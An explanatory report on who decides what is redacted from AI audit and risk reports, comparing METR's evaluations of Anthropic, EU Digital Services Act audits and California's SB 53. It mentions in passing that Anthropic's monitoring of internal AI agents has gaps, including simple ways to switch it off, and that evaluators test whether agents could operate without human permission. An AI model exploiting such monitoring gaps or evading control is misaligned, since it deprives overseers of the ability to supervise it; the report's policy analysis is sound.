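# Who decides what is redacted from AI audit reports: the auditor, the audited company or the regulator

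## What is redacted from an AI audit report, and who could decide

An AI audit report sets out what an outside party found when it examined an AI company or one of the company's systems. The auditor usually has access to information the public lacks, from unreleased models, internal test results, security arrangements and interviews with staff. The report therefore tends to exist in two versions, a full one for a few readers and a public one that has been redacted, meaning that parts were removed or masked before publication. The rules on who may redact a report vary considerably between regimes.

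In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AP (2026) summed up the result: Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also observed no bottleneck that would keep the pace from rising further. Its analysis of the possible bottlenecks, however, is absent from the public text. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted with regret that Anthropic had redacted it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.)

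METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice setting out the terms for redaction. Anthropic could redact any non-public information it had shared with METR. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions, and the arrangement was private, with no regulator to rule on the redactions.

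### What counts as an audit report

Some audits are required by law. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they meet their legal duties, including the duty to manage the risks of their recommendation algorithms. New York City requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools. In such cases, the auditor measures the company against duties that someone else wrote.

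Other reports begin with the company. In a risk report, a developer, or sometimes an evaluator, argues how dangerous a company's AI systems are. Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models and has asked METR to review several. For the first of these reviews, METR (2025) received the draft risk report in redacted and unredacted form and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, and both texts went through several revisions. This process produces two public documents, the risk report and the review, and either can be redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions in METR's own text, not those Anthropic had already made in its report.

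Evaluators also write reports from scratch, such as the acceleration assessment and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the latter, METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally and asked whether those agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Evaluators are also getting deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's, which makes its members embedded evaluators.

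Many of the people who do this work do not call it auditing. METR's *Updates* page lists reviews, evaluations, a comparison of AI companies' safety policies, and red-teaming exercises (attempts to defeat a safeguard), but no title containing the word "audit". METR has said that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits, partly because it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings with outsiders. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, described the later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science supports it, since companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly check.

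Some researchers want AI audits to be rigorous enough to deserve the name. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party, with deep and secure access to non-public information, rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest.

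For redaction, the difference in name matters less than the role of the evidence. A reader of a compliance audit can still learn which legal duty the company failed when some of the evidence is redacted. Cotra argues that no settled standard exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Without such a standard, the conclusion is a judgment, and a reader who cannot see the evidence has little to rely on except trust in the evaluator.

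### The usual grounds for withholding

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information from the public because it considers the information either useful to malicious actors or commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Laws provide further grounds for withholding information.

Trade secrets are the most contested ground for redaction. The evidence METR lost in November is an example. METR was trying to establish how quickly a laboratory's research was accelerating, which is also valuable information for a competitor. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories said that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Anthropic set itself the rule of redacting commercially sensitive text from its 2025 pilot risk report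 only where the public benefit did not justify disclosure, but Anthropic also decided when that was the case.

Security redactions cover details that would help someone get around a company's defenses. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of internal AI agents has gaps, including simple ways to switch it off. The specifics appear only in the unredacted version, because Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and the training data of future models.

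Misuse risk is about what people could do with the AI system itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a fault that gave about 50,000 contractors unfiltered access to Anthropic's models for eleven months. Anthropic closed the gap in April and disclosed it in August 2026. If the gap had still been open, the disclosure would have shown people who wanted to build weapons that they could get unfiltered access by becoming contractors. A passage that was rightly redacted because of misuse risk may therefore be harmless a few months later.

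That incident also shows why personal data might be redacted. Anthropic's staff read 92 of the contractors' and testers' conversations to look for abuse. An auditor who checked their work and reproduced the conversations in an appendix would publish the words of people who never agreed to it. The DSA lets a platform remove confidential information about its users as well as about itself.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, permits redactions to protect national security, among other grounds. If an evaluator tests whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon and the model's answers contain classified facts, neither the company nor the evaluator can waive the government's right to restrict that text.

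Only a public authority is likely to cite an open investigation as a reason to withhold information. EU rules on access to documents let an institution withhold a document if releasing it would undermine an investigation. The European Commission relied on this rule to withhold a risk report by the social platform X, which it was investigating at the time.

### Deciding as a set of separate powers

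In practice, "the right to redact" covers at least six separate powers. A company may hold some of them while an evaluator or a regulator holds the rest.

The audited company, which knows what it has told the evaluator in confidence, normally proposes the redactions. It also proposes how much to remove, whether a number, a paragraph or a whole incident. In the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic removed one incident entirely. The Next Web reported that a Claude model Anthropic had asked to review the draft objected to this, saying the report could have described the incident in more general terms.

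Someone then approves or refuses the cut. A contract can grant an approval right, which is the power to stop or change a whole report before publication, or a narrower clearance right, which is the power to decide which non-public information may appear in a report that someone else controls. Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for review and approval. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, the companies cleared the non-public facts they were willing to release, and METR wrote the public report from what was left. METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their consent.

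A company with an approval right can hold up a report because it dislikes the conclusion. A company with a clearance right cannot block or change the conclusion, or any argument based on public facts, but it can remove the facts that would have persuaded a skeptical reader. The November assessment shows the extent of this power. The company does not have to hold either right. A firm that files papers with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must request secrecy and give its reasons under oath, and the agency decides whether to grant it.

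Whoever controls how redactions are marked decides whether readers learn that something was removed. The table of contents of Anthropic's first risk report under its current safety policy has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix exists but not what it is about. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. It acknowledged that some "interesting pieces of color" had been removed without notice. A company can also avoid having to mark a redaction by leaving the information out of its report from the start. When METR prepared its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had no specific redactions to assess, and it did not review whether Anthropic was right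 to omit the evidence it did.

Explaining a redaction is a separate step from making it, and the audience for the explanation varies. Under the DSA, a platform sends its statement of reasons to regulators. Under SB 53, a developer describes the character of the redaction and the justification for it in the published document, as far as it can without revealing the secret. METR addresses readers through a redaction summary statement, a notice at the head of a report saying whether important information was removed without being described. Such a notice needs to cover material redactions, those whose content bears on whether the report's conclusions are right. Some explanations are less formal. In a comment on an internet forum, Sato listed the cuts in the GPT-5 evaluation, which included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions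 or tone. METR found in November that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what was redacted.

Another power is access to the full text. For its review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages that the public version lacks. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed METR and an internal review team all the redacted text and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate, but neither could veto them. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to a company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the November material.

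*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the commentator Brinsa (2026), compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and the comparison shows how much depends on the power to redact. According to the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, working from the private figures, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a criticism that only someone who had read both versions could make.

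The last power is the power to punish abuse. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the DSA, and California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. An evaluator in a voluntary arrangement cannot impose penalties. It can complain in public, to the extent its contract permits, or decline to work with the company again. The company can also leave. METR allowed each participant in its 2026 pilot to withdraw silently at any point before clearing information for the report.

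The combination of powers matters more than any single one. A platform under the DSA and Anthropic in its dealings with METR both choose their own redactions. But the platform must give the complete audit to an authority that can fine it, while METR, the outside evaluator that reads Anthropic's complete text, depends on the company for access.

### What each party knows and stands to gain

Evaluators have their own interests in what is redacted. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it wrote that this affected its choices in the pilot, including setting a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. Reuters described the fight over publication in the context of companies' hopes for trillion-dollar valuations when they list on the stock market. Brundage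 and colleagues argue against relying on governments alone, partly because governments may lack technical staff.

| Party | What it knows | What it may gain from secrecy | What it may gain from disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company | The full facts, and which of them a rival could use | A lead over competitors; less embarrassment; safer defenses | Trust from customers, investors and insurers |
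| Auditor or evaluator | What its conclusions rest on, within what the company showed it; sometimes how several companies compare | Continued access and good relations | A reputation for independence; findings that others can check |
| Regulator | The legal duties, other companies' filings and, where the law provides, the full text | An undisturbed investigation; protection of state secrets; readier cooperation from companies | Outside help in spotting violations; public confidence in its supervision |
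| Public, including researchers | The published version only | Protection from misuse and of personal data | The means to judge the risk and to question the other three |

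## Digital Services Act audits: the platform redacts and the Commission checks afterwards

The DSA lets the audited company decide first what to redact. The audited companies are very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators can object later, but the company needs no outside approval before a redaction takes effect.

### How the audits reach AI

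These audits cover AI when it is part of an online service. The most common case is the recommender system, the algorithm that picks which posts, videos or products a user sees and in what order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed auditing rules. It requires auditors to analyze a platform's algorithmic systems, and to test them where the auditor has reasonable doubts about what the company has said. The Commission also mentioned that auditors may have to assess applications built on large language models, "such as chat functionalities".

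The yearly audit of a designated platform or search engine can therefore cover a chatbot built into it. A stand-alone chatbot falls under the audit rules only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine itself. The first audited period would start four months after the Commission notifies the company. The auditor would then have up to a year to finish, and the company would have three more months to publish. The first results could thus appear as late as nineteen months after notification, and by then the company may well have replaced the AI models that the auditor examined.

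KPMG (2026) noted that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no audit report as of December 2025, but neither was necessarily late. The Commission had designated Temu at the end of May 2024 and XNXX that July, so Temu's nineteen months ran to the end of December 2025 and XNXX's into February 2026.

### From the audit to the public version

Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's online copy of the law, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the company chooses the auditor for its yearly audit. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer its questions.

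The auditor writes the full report, and the European Commission's rules forbid the company to interfere with it or to use contract terms to influence the auditor's analysis or opinion. The auditor gives a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each legal duty, and a single negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. At this stage the company has no approval right like the one some AI developers have held over evaluators' reports.

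The company's power begins once it has the report. Article 42(4) of the adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires it to send the report without undue delay to the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of establishment, the national regulator in the EU country where the company is based. For X, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the audit is not positive, the company has a month to adopt an audit implementation report, in which it either accepts the auditor's recommendations or justifies rejecting them.

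Within three months of receiving the audit, the company must publish both documents, along with its own assessment of the risks its service creates and the measures it has taken against them. The European Commission says the public should be able to compare the company's account of its risks with the auditor's.

X's 2025 audit illustrates the delay. It covered August 24, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and the report is dated September 1, 2025 (X, 2025). If X received the report that day, it had until about December 1 to publish it. By then the earliest events in the audit were fifteen months old, which ought to weaken some claims of commercial secrecy. The regulators could have had the full text for most of the three months X had to publish, but the DSA does not require them to approve the public version.

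### What a company may remove

Article 42(5) allows the company to remove information if it considers that publication might have one of four effects:

- disclosing confidential information of the company or its users
- causing significant vulnerabilities for the security of the service
- undermining public security
- harming users

A platform might cite the first ground to remove the weight its recommender gives to each signal, and the second to remove a description of how it detects fake accounts. The third could cover its dealings with the police over a terrorist threat, and the fourth the details of a harassment victim's complaint.

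The wording gives the company wide discretion, since it need only "consider" that publication "might" do one of these things. The European Commission reads the power much more narrowly in questions and answers first published in November 2024. It wants redactions to be exceptional and published reports to be as complete as possible. It says a company must justify each redaction separately and cannot claim confidentiality for an entire risk assessment. This is the Commission's interpretation of the law, and a company could dispute it in the EU courts.

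For confidential information, the Commission uses a test from *Bank Austria Creditanstalt*, a case about how much of a cartel decision the Commission could publish over a bank's objections. The information must meet three conditions:

1. Only a limited number of people know it.
2. Its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm to whoever supplied it or to someone else.
3. The interest that disclosure would harm objectively deserves protection, once weighed against the public interest in publication.

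Suppose an auditor finds that a video platform's recommender gives heavy weight to how long teenagers keep watching, and the platform wants to redact the figure for that weight. If only a few engineers know the figure, the first condition is met. The second may be met too, since competitors could copy the figure and spammers could exploit it. The third is harder to meet, because the figure would help parents and researchers judge a danger to minors. In the bank's case, a public authority weighed the interest in secrecy against the interest in disclosure, and a court reviewed the result. Under the DSA, the platform does this weighing first, even though it has an interest in secrecy.

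The three conditions apply only to confidentiality. The Commission adds no comparable test to the wording of Article 42(5) for the other grounds, so a company with a weak confidentiality claim may have a reason to present the same passage as a security matter.

The European Commission also says that the company should mark removed text, for instance with a black bar, so that the public can see how much is missing. It objects to silent redactions, in which the company deletes words without marking the gap, because readers then cannot tell whether or where anything was removed. Readers can count black bars and compare platforms, but the count does not show which redactions are material, since a bar two words long could cover an employee's name or the figure on which a finding depends.

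A company may paraphrase confidential text where absolutely necessary. A paraphrase preserves more of the meaning than a black bar, but it can mislead. The Commission did not specify that companies must mark paraphrases, so a reader could mistake the company's wording for the auditor's.

### Only the regulators receive the reasons

The platform sends its statement of reasons to the European Commission and the national regulator together with the complete reports. If it relies on confidentiality, it must show in the statement that the information meets all three conditions. The Commission will not accept generic or partly substantiated claims.

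The public does not receive this statement, and the DSA, unlike SB 53, does not require a public explanation of redactions. Readers of the published audit can see that text is missing but not which of the four grounds the company relied on, so they cannot tell whether it was protecting a trade secret or its users. The authorities may also refuse to release the full text, as the Commission did with X's risk report.

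A company could give a reason for each redaction without revealing what was redacted, for example by printing "security" or "confidential information" beside each black bar. In reply to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that releasing risk assessments early could discourage companies from including certain information in them. That is an argument for keeping the full reports private, but a weak one for withholding all of the reasons for redactions.

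### Who prepares the public version

Where publication makes it necessary, Article 37(2) requires a separate version of the audit report that contains nothing "that could reasonably be considered to be confidential". It does not specify who prepares this version. The auditor could be responsible, since the provision is in the article on audits and the auditor writes the report. However, the same sentence of Article 37(2) covers the audit implementation report, which the company writes, and Article 42(5) lets the company remove information. The European Commission did not resolve the question in the Delegated Regulation. It set out a detailed template for the full report and stated that the template does not affect the rules on publication.

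The choice of article matters because the two set different standards. Article 37(2) requires that the information can reasonably be regarded as confidential, whereas Article 42(5) initially requires only that the company considers it confidential, and also allows three further grounds for redaction.

In the published audits, the companies take responsibility for publication. In BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), X's management lists making the report public "in redacted form, where applicable" as one of its duties. BDO's list of its own duties ends with giving its opinion to X. EY's list in *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) also ends with giving an opinion to the company, though EY refers readers to its contract for other duties. Neither auditor lists checking that the redacted version still gives a fair picture of the full report. The DSA also does not require a notice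 like METR's redaction summary statement.

The contract between the company and the auditor might contain more detail on this. The Delegated Regulation requires them to annex it to the audit report, partly so that others can see the terms the auditor worked under. In the public version of X's 2025 audit, the annex consists of a heading and the word "CONFIDENTIAL". The table of contents of YouTube's audit lists one page for the contract, out of about 150.

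The DSA also doesn't specify who inside the company should decide what to redact. Compliance officers, who must be independent of the company's operations, organize and supervise its part in the audit, but Article 42(5) refers only to the "provider". In 2024 X's auditor found that X's compliance staff had struggled to assert their authority. If they argued for publishing a passage that the business side wanted to remove, they could well have lost.

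### What is missing from the published audits

The public versions of X's audits for 2024 and 2025 and YouTube's for 2024, each by a different auditor, give some idea of how companies have used their power to redact. All three audits ended in a negative overall opinion, which the companies published. The four grounds for redaction don't allow a company to remove an opinion because it is embarrassing, and it would be hard to argue that a negative opinion is itself confidential.

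The redactions in X's 2025 audit mostly concern the evidence. For each duty, BDO lists the people it questioned and the documents it inspected. In the ten entries covering Articles 41(2) to 42(5), on compliance staff and public reporting, every interview description lacks the interviewee's name or role. The same entries describe seventeen inspections of documents or web pages, but ten do not identify what BDO inspected. The other seven all refer to public web pages.

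The missing details can affect how far a reader trusts a verdict. One of these entries concerns the independence of X's head of compliance. BDO began by interviewing someone and reached a positive conclusion. An interview with a board member would be reasonable evidence for that conclusion, but an interview with the head of compliance would be much weaker. A reader of the public version cannot tell whom BDO interviewed, or whether the documents it inspected were formal policies or records of what people did. It is hard to see from outside how disclosing the title of a governance document could seriously harm X, but any explanation X gave would be in the statement of reasons.

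The auditors withheld some of the information themselves. The Commission's template asks for the name and professional email address of each member of the audit team. BDO left out the names for privacy and offered a complete list on request. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which the consultancy FTI wrote, has gaps where the names of FTI's staff should be. FTI also declined to annex documents proving its qualifications, because of "the potential for unlimited distribution", and offered to share them in confidence with anyone who asked in writing.

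FTI's decision shows a weakness in having two versions of the report. The full version is supposed to be complete because the company can redact the public one. FTI could have annexed the documents and left X to remove them, but it expected publication and kept them out of both versions, so the regulators also had to ask for them.

X also kept some information from FTI. According to the audit, X regarded some of what FTI requested as commercially sensitive or legally privileged, and this "reduced evidence collection in some areas". FTI could not determine, for example, whether X handled users' reports of illegal content in a timely and objective way, though it did not say that privilege was the cause. When a company withholds evidence from its auditor, it never enters the report, so there is no redaction to mark or justify. In the report, the auditor can only explain what it was unable to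 audit.

Google labels its public versions more clearly. Every page of YouTube's 2024 audit is labelled "Non-Confidential Version", as is the Google Play audit that Google (2025) published a year later. The public copy of X's 2024 audit still has "CONFIDENTIAL" on its cover. Readers can infer from Google's label that a confidential version probably exists, but not how much Google removed or from which pages, so the label is no substitute for marking each redaction.

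### What readers learn about the algorithms

In CDT's *Civil society statement on meaningful transparency of risk assessments* (2024), campaign groups said that outsiders need to see how a risk assessment influenced a service's design, including its algorithms. Otherwise, they argued, the assessment could be a mere formality.

The public version of X's 2024 audit report includes several criticisms of the company. The auditor, FTI, found that X's terms of service did not adequately explain the main parameters of its recommender systems, and it judged X's measures against systemic risks to be ineffective. It told X to carry out a full risk assessment of each recommender system. FTI also could not properly test whether users could switch off profiling in the system that orders conversations, because X had only just added the option.

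A year later the public learned less about the same subject, mainly because of a gap in the audit rather than redaction. The Commission had opened proceedings against X over ten provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risk, and BDO reached no substantive conclusion on any of the ten. BDO said it had not obtained enough documentation of the reasons for the proceedings to design its tests, so secrecy around the Commission's investigation contributed to the gap.

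Even the full version of YouTube's audit is limited. EY examined only certain aspects of some of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and it gave no assurance about how the company designs, runs or monitors them. Readers can see the auditors' recommendations on recommender transparency and risk assessment in Google's later response, its *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025).

Other auditors also read these reports. The European Commission's rules require auditors to consider the published audits of similar platforms when deciding where the risk of a mistake is greatest. BDO did so in its audit of X. An auditor who wants to learn how another auditor tested a different company's recommender has to work from the redacted text, as the public does.

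### The checks that follow publication

The next year's auditor could provide one check on redactions. The audit covers compliance with Article 42, so the auditor has to decide whether the company followed the rules on publication and redaction. Where the law requires a company to report publicly, the European Commission also requires auditors to assess whether omissions make the information misleading. An auditor who applied this rule to the previous year's public version would look for redactions that made it misleading.

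The three audits contain little about redaction. EY did not test Articles 42(4) and 42(5) in 2024, and Google's management listed both as not applicable. The duty to publish these reports begins only with the first audit. FTI recorded X's confirmation that it had removed nothing from its "Transparency Reports". The DSA uses that term for separate reports on content moderation.

By the time of the 2025 audit, X had published its first set of reports, so BDO could check its compliance. BDO gave X a positive verdict on both provisions, confirming that X had sent its risk assessment to the authorities and had published the required reports on time. BDO does not describe any test of whether the redactions fitted the four grounds, or any check that X had sent a statement of reasons.

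The Commission is better placed to judge the redactions because it has the full text, the public text and the company's reasons. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it checks after publication whether the company has removed too much. If it finds redactions unjustified, it may treat them as an infringement of the DSA, which exposes the company to a fine of up to 6 percent of turnover. But companies also have a reason to redact generously. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising the firm's audits, warns potential clients that customers, competitors and the media will see any non-compliance.

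There is little sign that the Commission has used this power against redactions. Its reply to the Ombudsman described the power but gave no example of its use. BDO lists ten provisions on which the Commission had open proceedings against X at the end of August 2025, and Article 42 is not among them. Companies may be following the rules, or the Commission may be raising its objections privately, or it may have more urgent cases. Outsiders cannot tell, because Article 42 does not require the Commission to publish the results of its check.

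Checking redactions after publication favors the company, even if the Commission is diligent. An excessive redaction hides information from the day the report is published, when journalists and researchers are most likely to read it. Article 42 sets no deadline for the Commission's check, so an objection may come after the next year's audit is out. The article also gives readers no procedure for contesting a redaction.

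## California's SB 53: the developer redacts and explains itself to the public

SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish documents about how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not require an independent audit. Developers can redact these documents if they tell the public what kind of information they removed and why, whereas under the DSA only regulators receive the reasons. Some of the documents must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to include what the evaluators wrote.

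### The companies and their documents

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

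A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

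The framework must cover the developer's approach to using third parties to assess these risks, but it need not commit the developer to hiring any. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, notes that the bill sets no particular standards and simply has developers explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk.

The other main document is the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A sentence naming the evaluator and describing its task might satisfy the last requirement. The developer does not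 have to publish the evaluator's report or reveal whether a contract gave the developer the right to approve it.

### The audit duty that California dropped

California came close to requiring audits twice. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor. Developers would have given the public and the attorney general redacted copies of the records the bill required, and the attorney general could have asked for unredacted copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

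Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025, but he agreed to add one. The committee's analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), contains the proposed text. From 2030, an independent auditor would have examined each large developer every year, reported whether it had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and identified any passages too vague to judge compliance. The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because the market for AI audits was still immature.

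The public would have seen very little of these audits. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. The auditor would have written a high-level summary and sent it to the attorney general. The public could not have obtained that summary under California's public records law, but the attorney general would have published anonymized, aggregated information once a year. The developer would have had no formal power to redact what the attorney general read, and the auditor would have faced a fine of up to $10,000 for knowingly leaving out a material fact.

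Legislators removed the audit duty over the summer. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the bill's successive versions, shows the duty in one version but not in the later ones. The September committee analysis lists the deletion among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". At the September 11 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, said the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.

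Two less noticed deletions from the July text may matter more for redaction. The first would have made a developer disclose any limits it had placed on what a third party could tell the public or government officials about its assessment. Readers would have learned whether an evaluator had been free to publish, which is often unclear from the evaluator's report. The second protected outside organizations that assess catastrophic risk, and their staff, if they took concerns to the attorney general. The final law covers only employees, which, as the committee pointed out in September, leaves auditors and red-teamers without the bill's whistleblower protection. An evaluator that sees a developer abuse its power to redact would have to check its own contract before reporting the abuse.

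### What a developer may redact

The redaction clause lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" for one of five purposes:

- protecting the developer's trade secrets
- protecting the developer's cybersecurity
- protecting public safety
- protecting the national security of the United States
- complying with federal or state law

A developer does not need anyone's approval for a redaction before publication, and neither does a platform under the DSA. But SB 53's test is stricter as written. A platform may remove information if it "considers" that publication "might" do certain kinds of harm. Under SB 53, the redaction must be necessary, and a developer's honest belief that it was would not be enough if a court disagreed.

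Suppose a paragraph in a framework commits the developer to delaying a release if a model correctly answers more than 60 percent of a secret set of virology questions, and quotes two of the questions. The developer could probably redact the two questions to protect public safety. It would be harder to justify redacting the 60 percent figure, which wouldn't help anyone make a virus, and harder still to justify redacting the whole paragraph, since removing only the questions would protect the public just as well.

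SB 53 does not define trade secrets, but California law generally uses the term for information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what an AI developer knows about its own models could qualify. If a redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret, SB 53 does not require weighing that protection against the public's interest in seeing the information. A developer could therefore withhold a trade secret that was also the best evidence of a danger, provided that what remained was not misleading. The European Commission's test for confidential information under the DSA does require weighing the public interest.

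The clause also protects only the developer's own trade secrets, so the developer needs another ground to redact a supplier's. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator does not by itself justify a redaction, because it is a contract rather than a federal or state law. The clause has no general ground for redacting commercially sensitive information that is not a trade secret, such as an embarrassing delay.

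The clause applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with these sections of the law. If METR publishes its own report on a model, SB 53 neither gives the developer a right to redact it nor limits any such right the developer has by contract.

### The duty to explain

For each redaction, the developer must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published document. SB 53 does not define "character", but it most naturally means the kind of information removed. A developer might write that, to protect cybersecurity, it had removed two sentences on how staff gain access to model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). A reader would then know the subject, length and reason for the redaction, and could ask whether the missing sentences affect the conclusion.

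The duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some such exception is unavoidable. If a developer has found a way to switch off its own monitoring, an attacker could learn that one exists just from the words "a method of disabling our monitoring". But the developer decides how much it can safely describe, so the exception is the easiest part of the clause to abuse.

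The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed this duty, writing that making developers justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring them to disclose trade secrets, cybersecurity information or other confidential material at all. The final law kept the duty, but the groups got some of what they wanted because it requires less detailed disclosure. It asks for a description of the developer's approach and summaries of risk assessments, where the July text required a safety protocol "in specific detail" and the assessments' results.

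The change makes it easy for developers to avoid the duty to explain. A developer can leave a sensitive finding out of a summary and arguably has made no redaction, because it never removed anything from a finished document. The law would then not require it to mark or describe the omission. The main protection left to readers would be the ban on misleading statements.

### Who can obtain the full text

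SB 53 requires a developer to keep the unredacted information for five years. It does not require the developer to send the information to anyone, and it gives no one a specific right to see it. This makes it weaker on this point than SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies, and the DSA, under which regulators receive the complete audit without having to ask.

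The attorney general still has ways to get the redacted text. In a lawsuit against a developer under SB 53, the attorney general could demand relevant documents under the ordinary rules of civil litigation, and a redacted passage would plainly be relevant if the case were about whether the redaction was necessary. The attorney general also has general powers under California law to subpoena documents during an investigation. The five-year rule is useful mainly because it preserves the evidence for such a lawsuit or investigation. But the attorney general sees the same redacted document as everyone else, so it is hard to know when to ask for the full text.

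An employee could alert the attorney general to an improper redaction. SB 53 protects employees who make such reports if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Someone on a safety team who knew that a passage marked as a trade secret was merely embarrassing could report it as a violation. This part of the law would probably not protect a colleague in the communications department who prepared the public version, though California's general whistleblower law might.

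The public has no comparable route. Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53, and a public records request covers only what the state holds, which normally does not include the full text.

### False statements and penalties

Under SB 53, frontier developers may not say anything "materially false or misleading" about how likely their models are to contribute to a catastrophe, or about what they are doing to prevent one. A large frontier developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its own framework. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or a voluntary risk report.

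A redaction can make a true statement misleading. For example, a developer might state in its transparency report that an outside evaluator found no sign that a model could escape the developer's control, but redact as a trade secret the fact that the evaluator had two days with the model and could not see its reasoning. The published statement would be accurate, but it would reassure readers far more than the evaluator intended. The attorney general could argue that the developer had made a misleading statement even if the redacted details really were trade secrets.

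The developer would have a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone would not excuse a careless redaction. The legislature added this exception in the same round of amendments that removed the audits. The defense could be strong in practice, because there is no settled standard for how much detail a summary of AI risk should contain.

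Civil penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. The July amendments would have allowed up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The penalty clause does not mention redactions, but it covers a developer that fails to publish "a compliant document", and a document with unnecessary or unexplained redactions is arguably not compliant. Under this wording, ten bad redactions in one report might count as a single violation.

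A $1 million penalty is small for any large frontier developer, at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. The DSA's maximum of 6 percent would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit could still hurt a developer through bad publicity and because it would have to hand over the redacted text.

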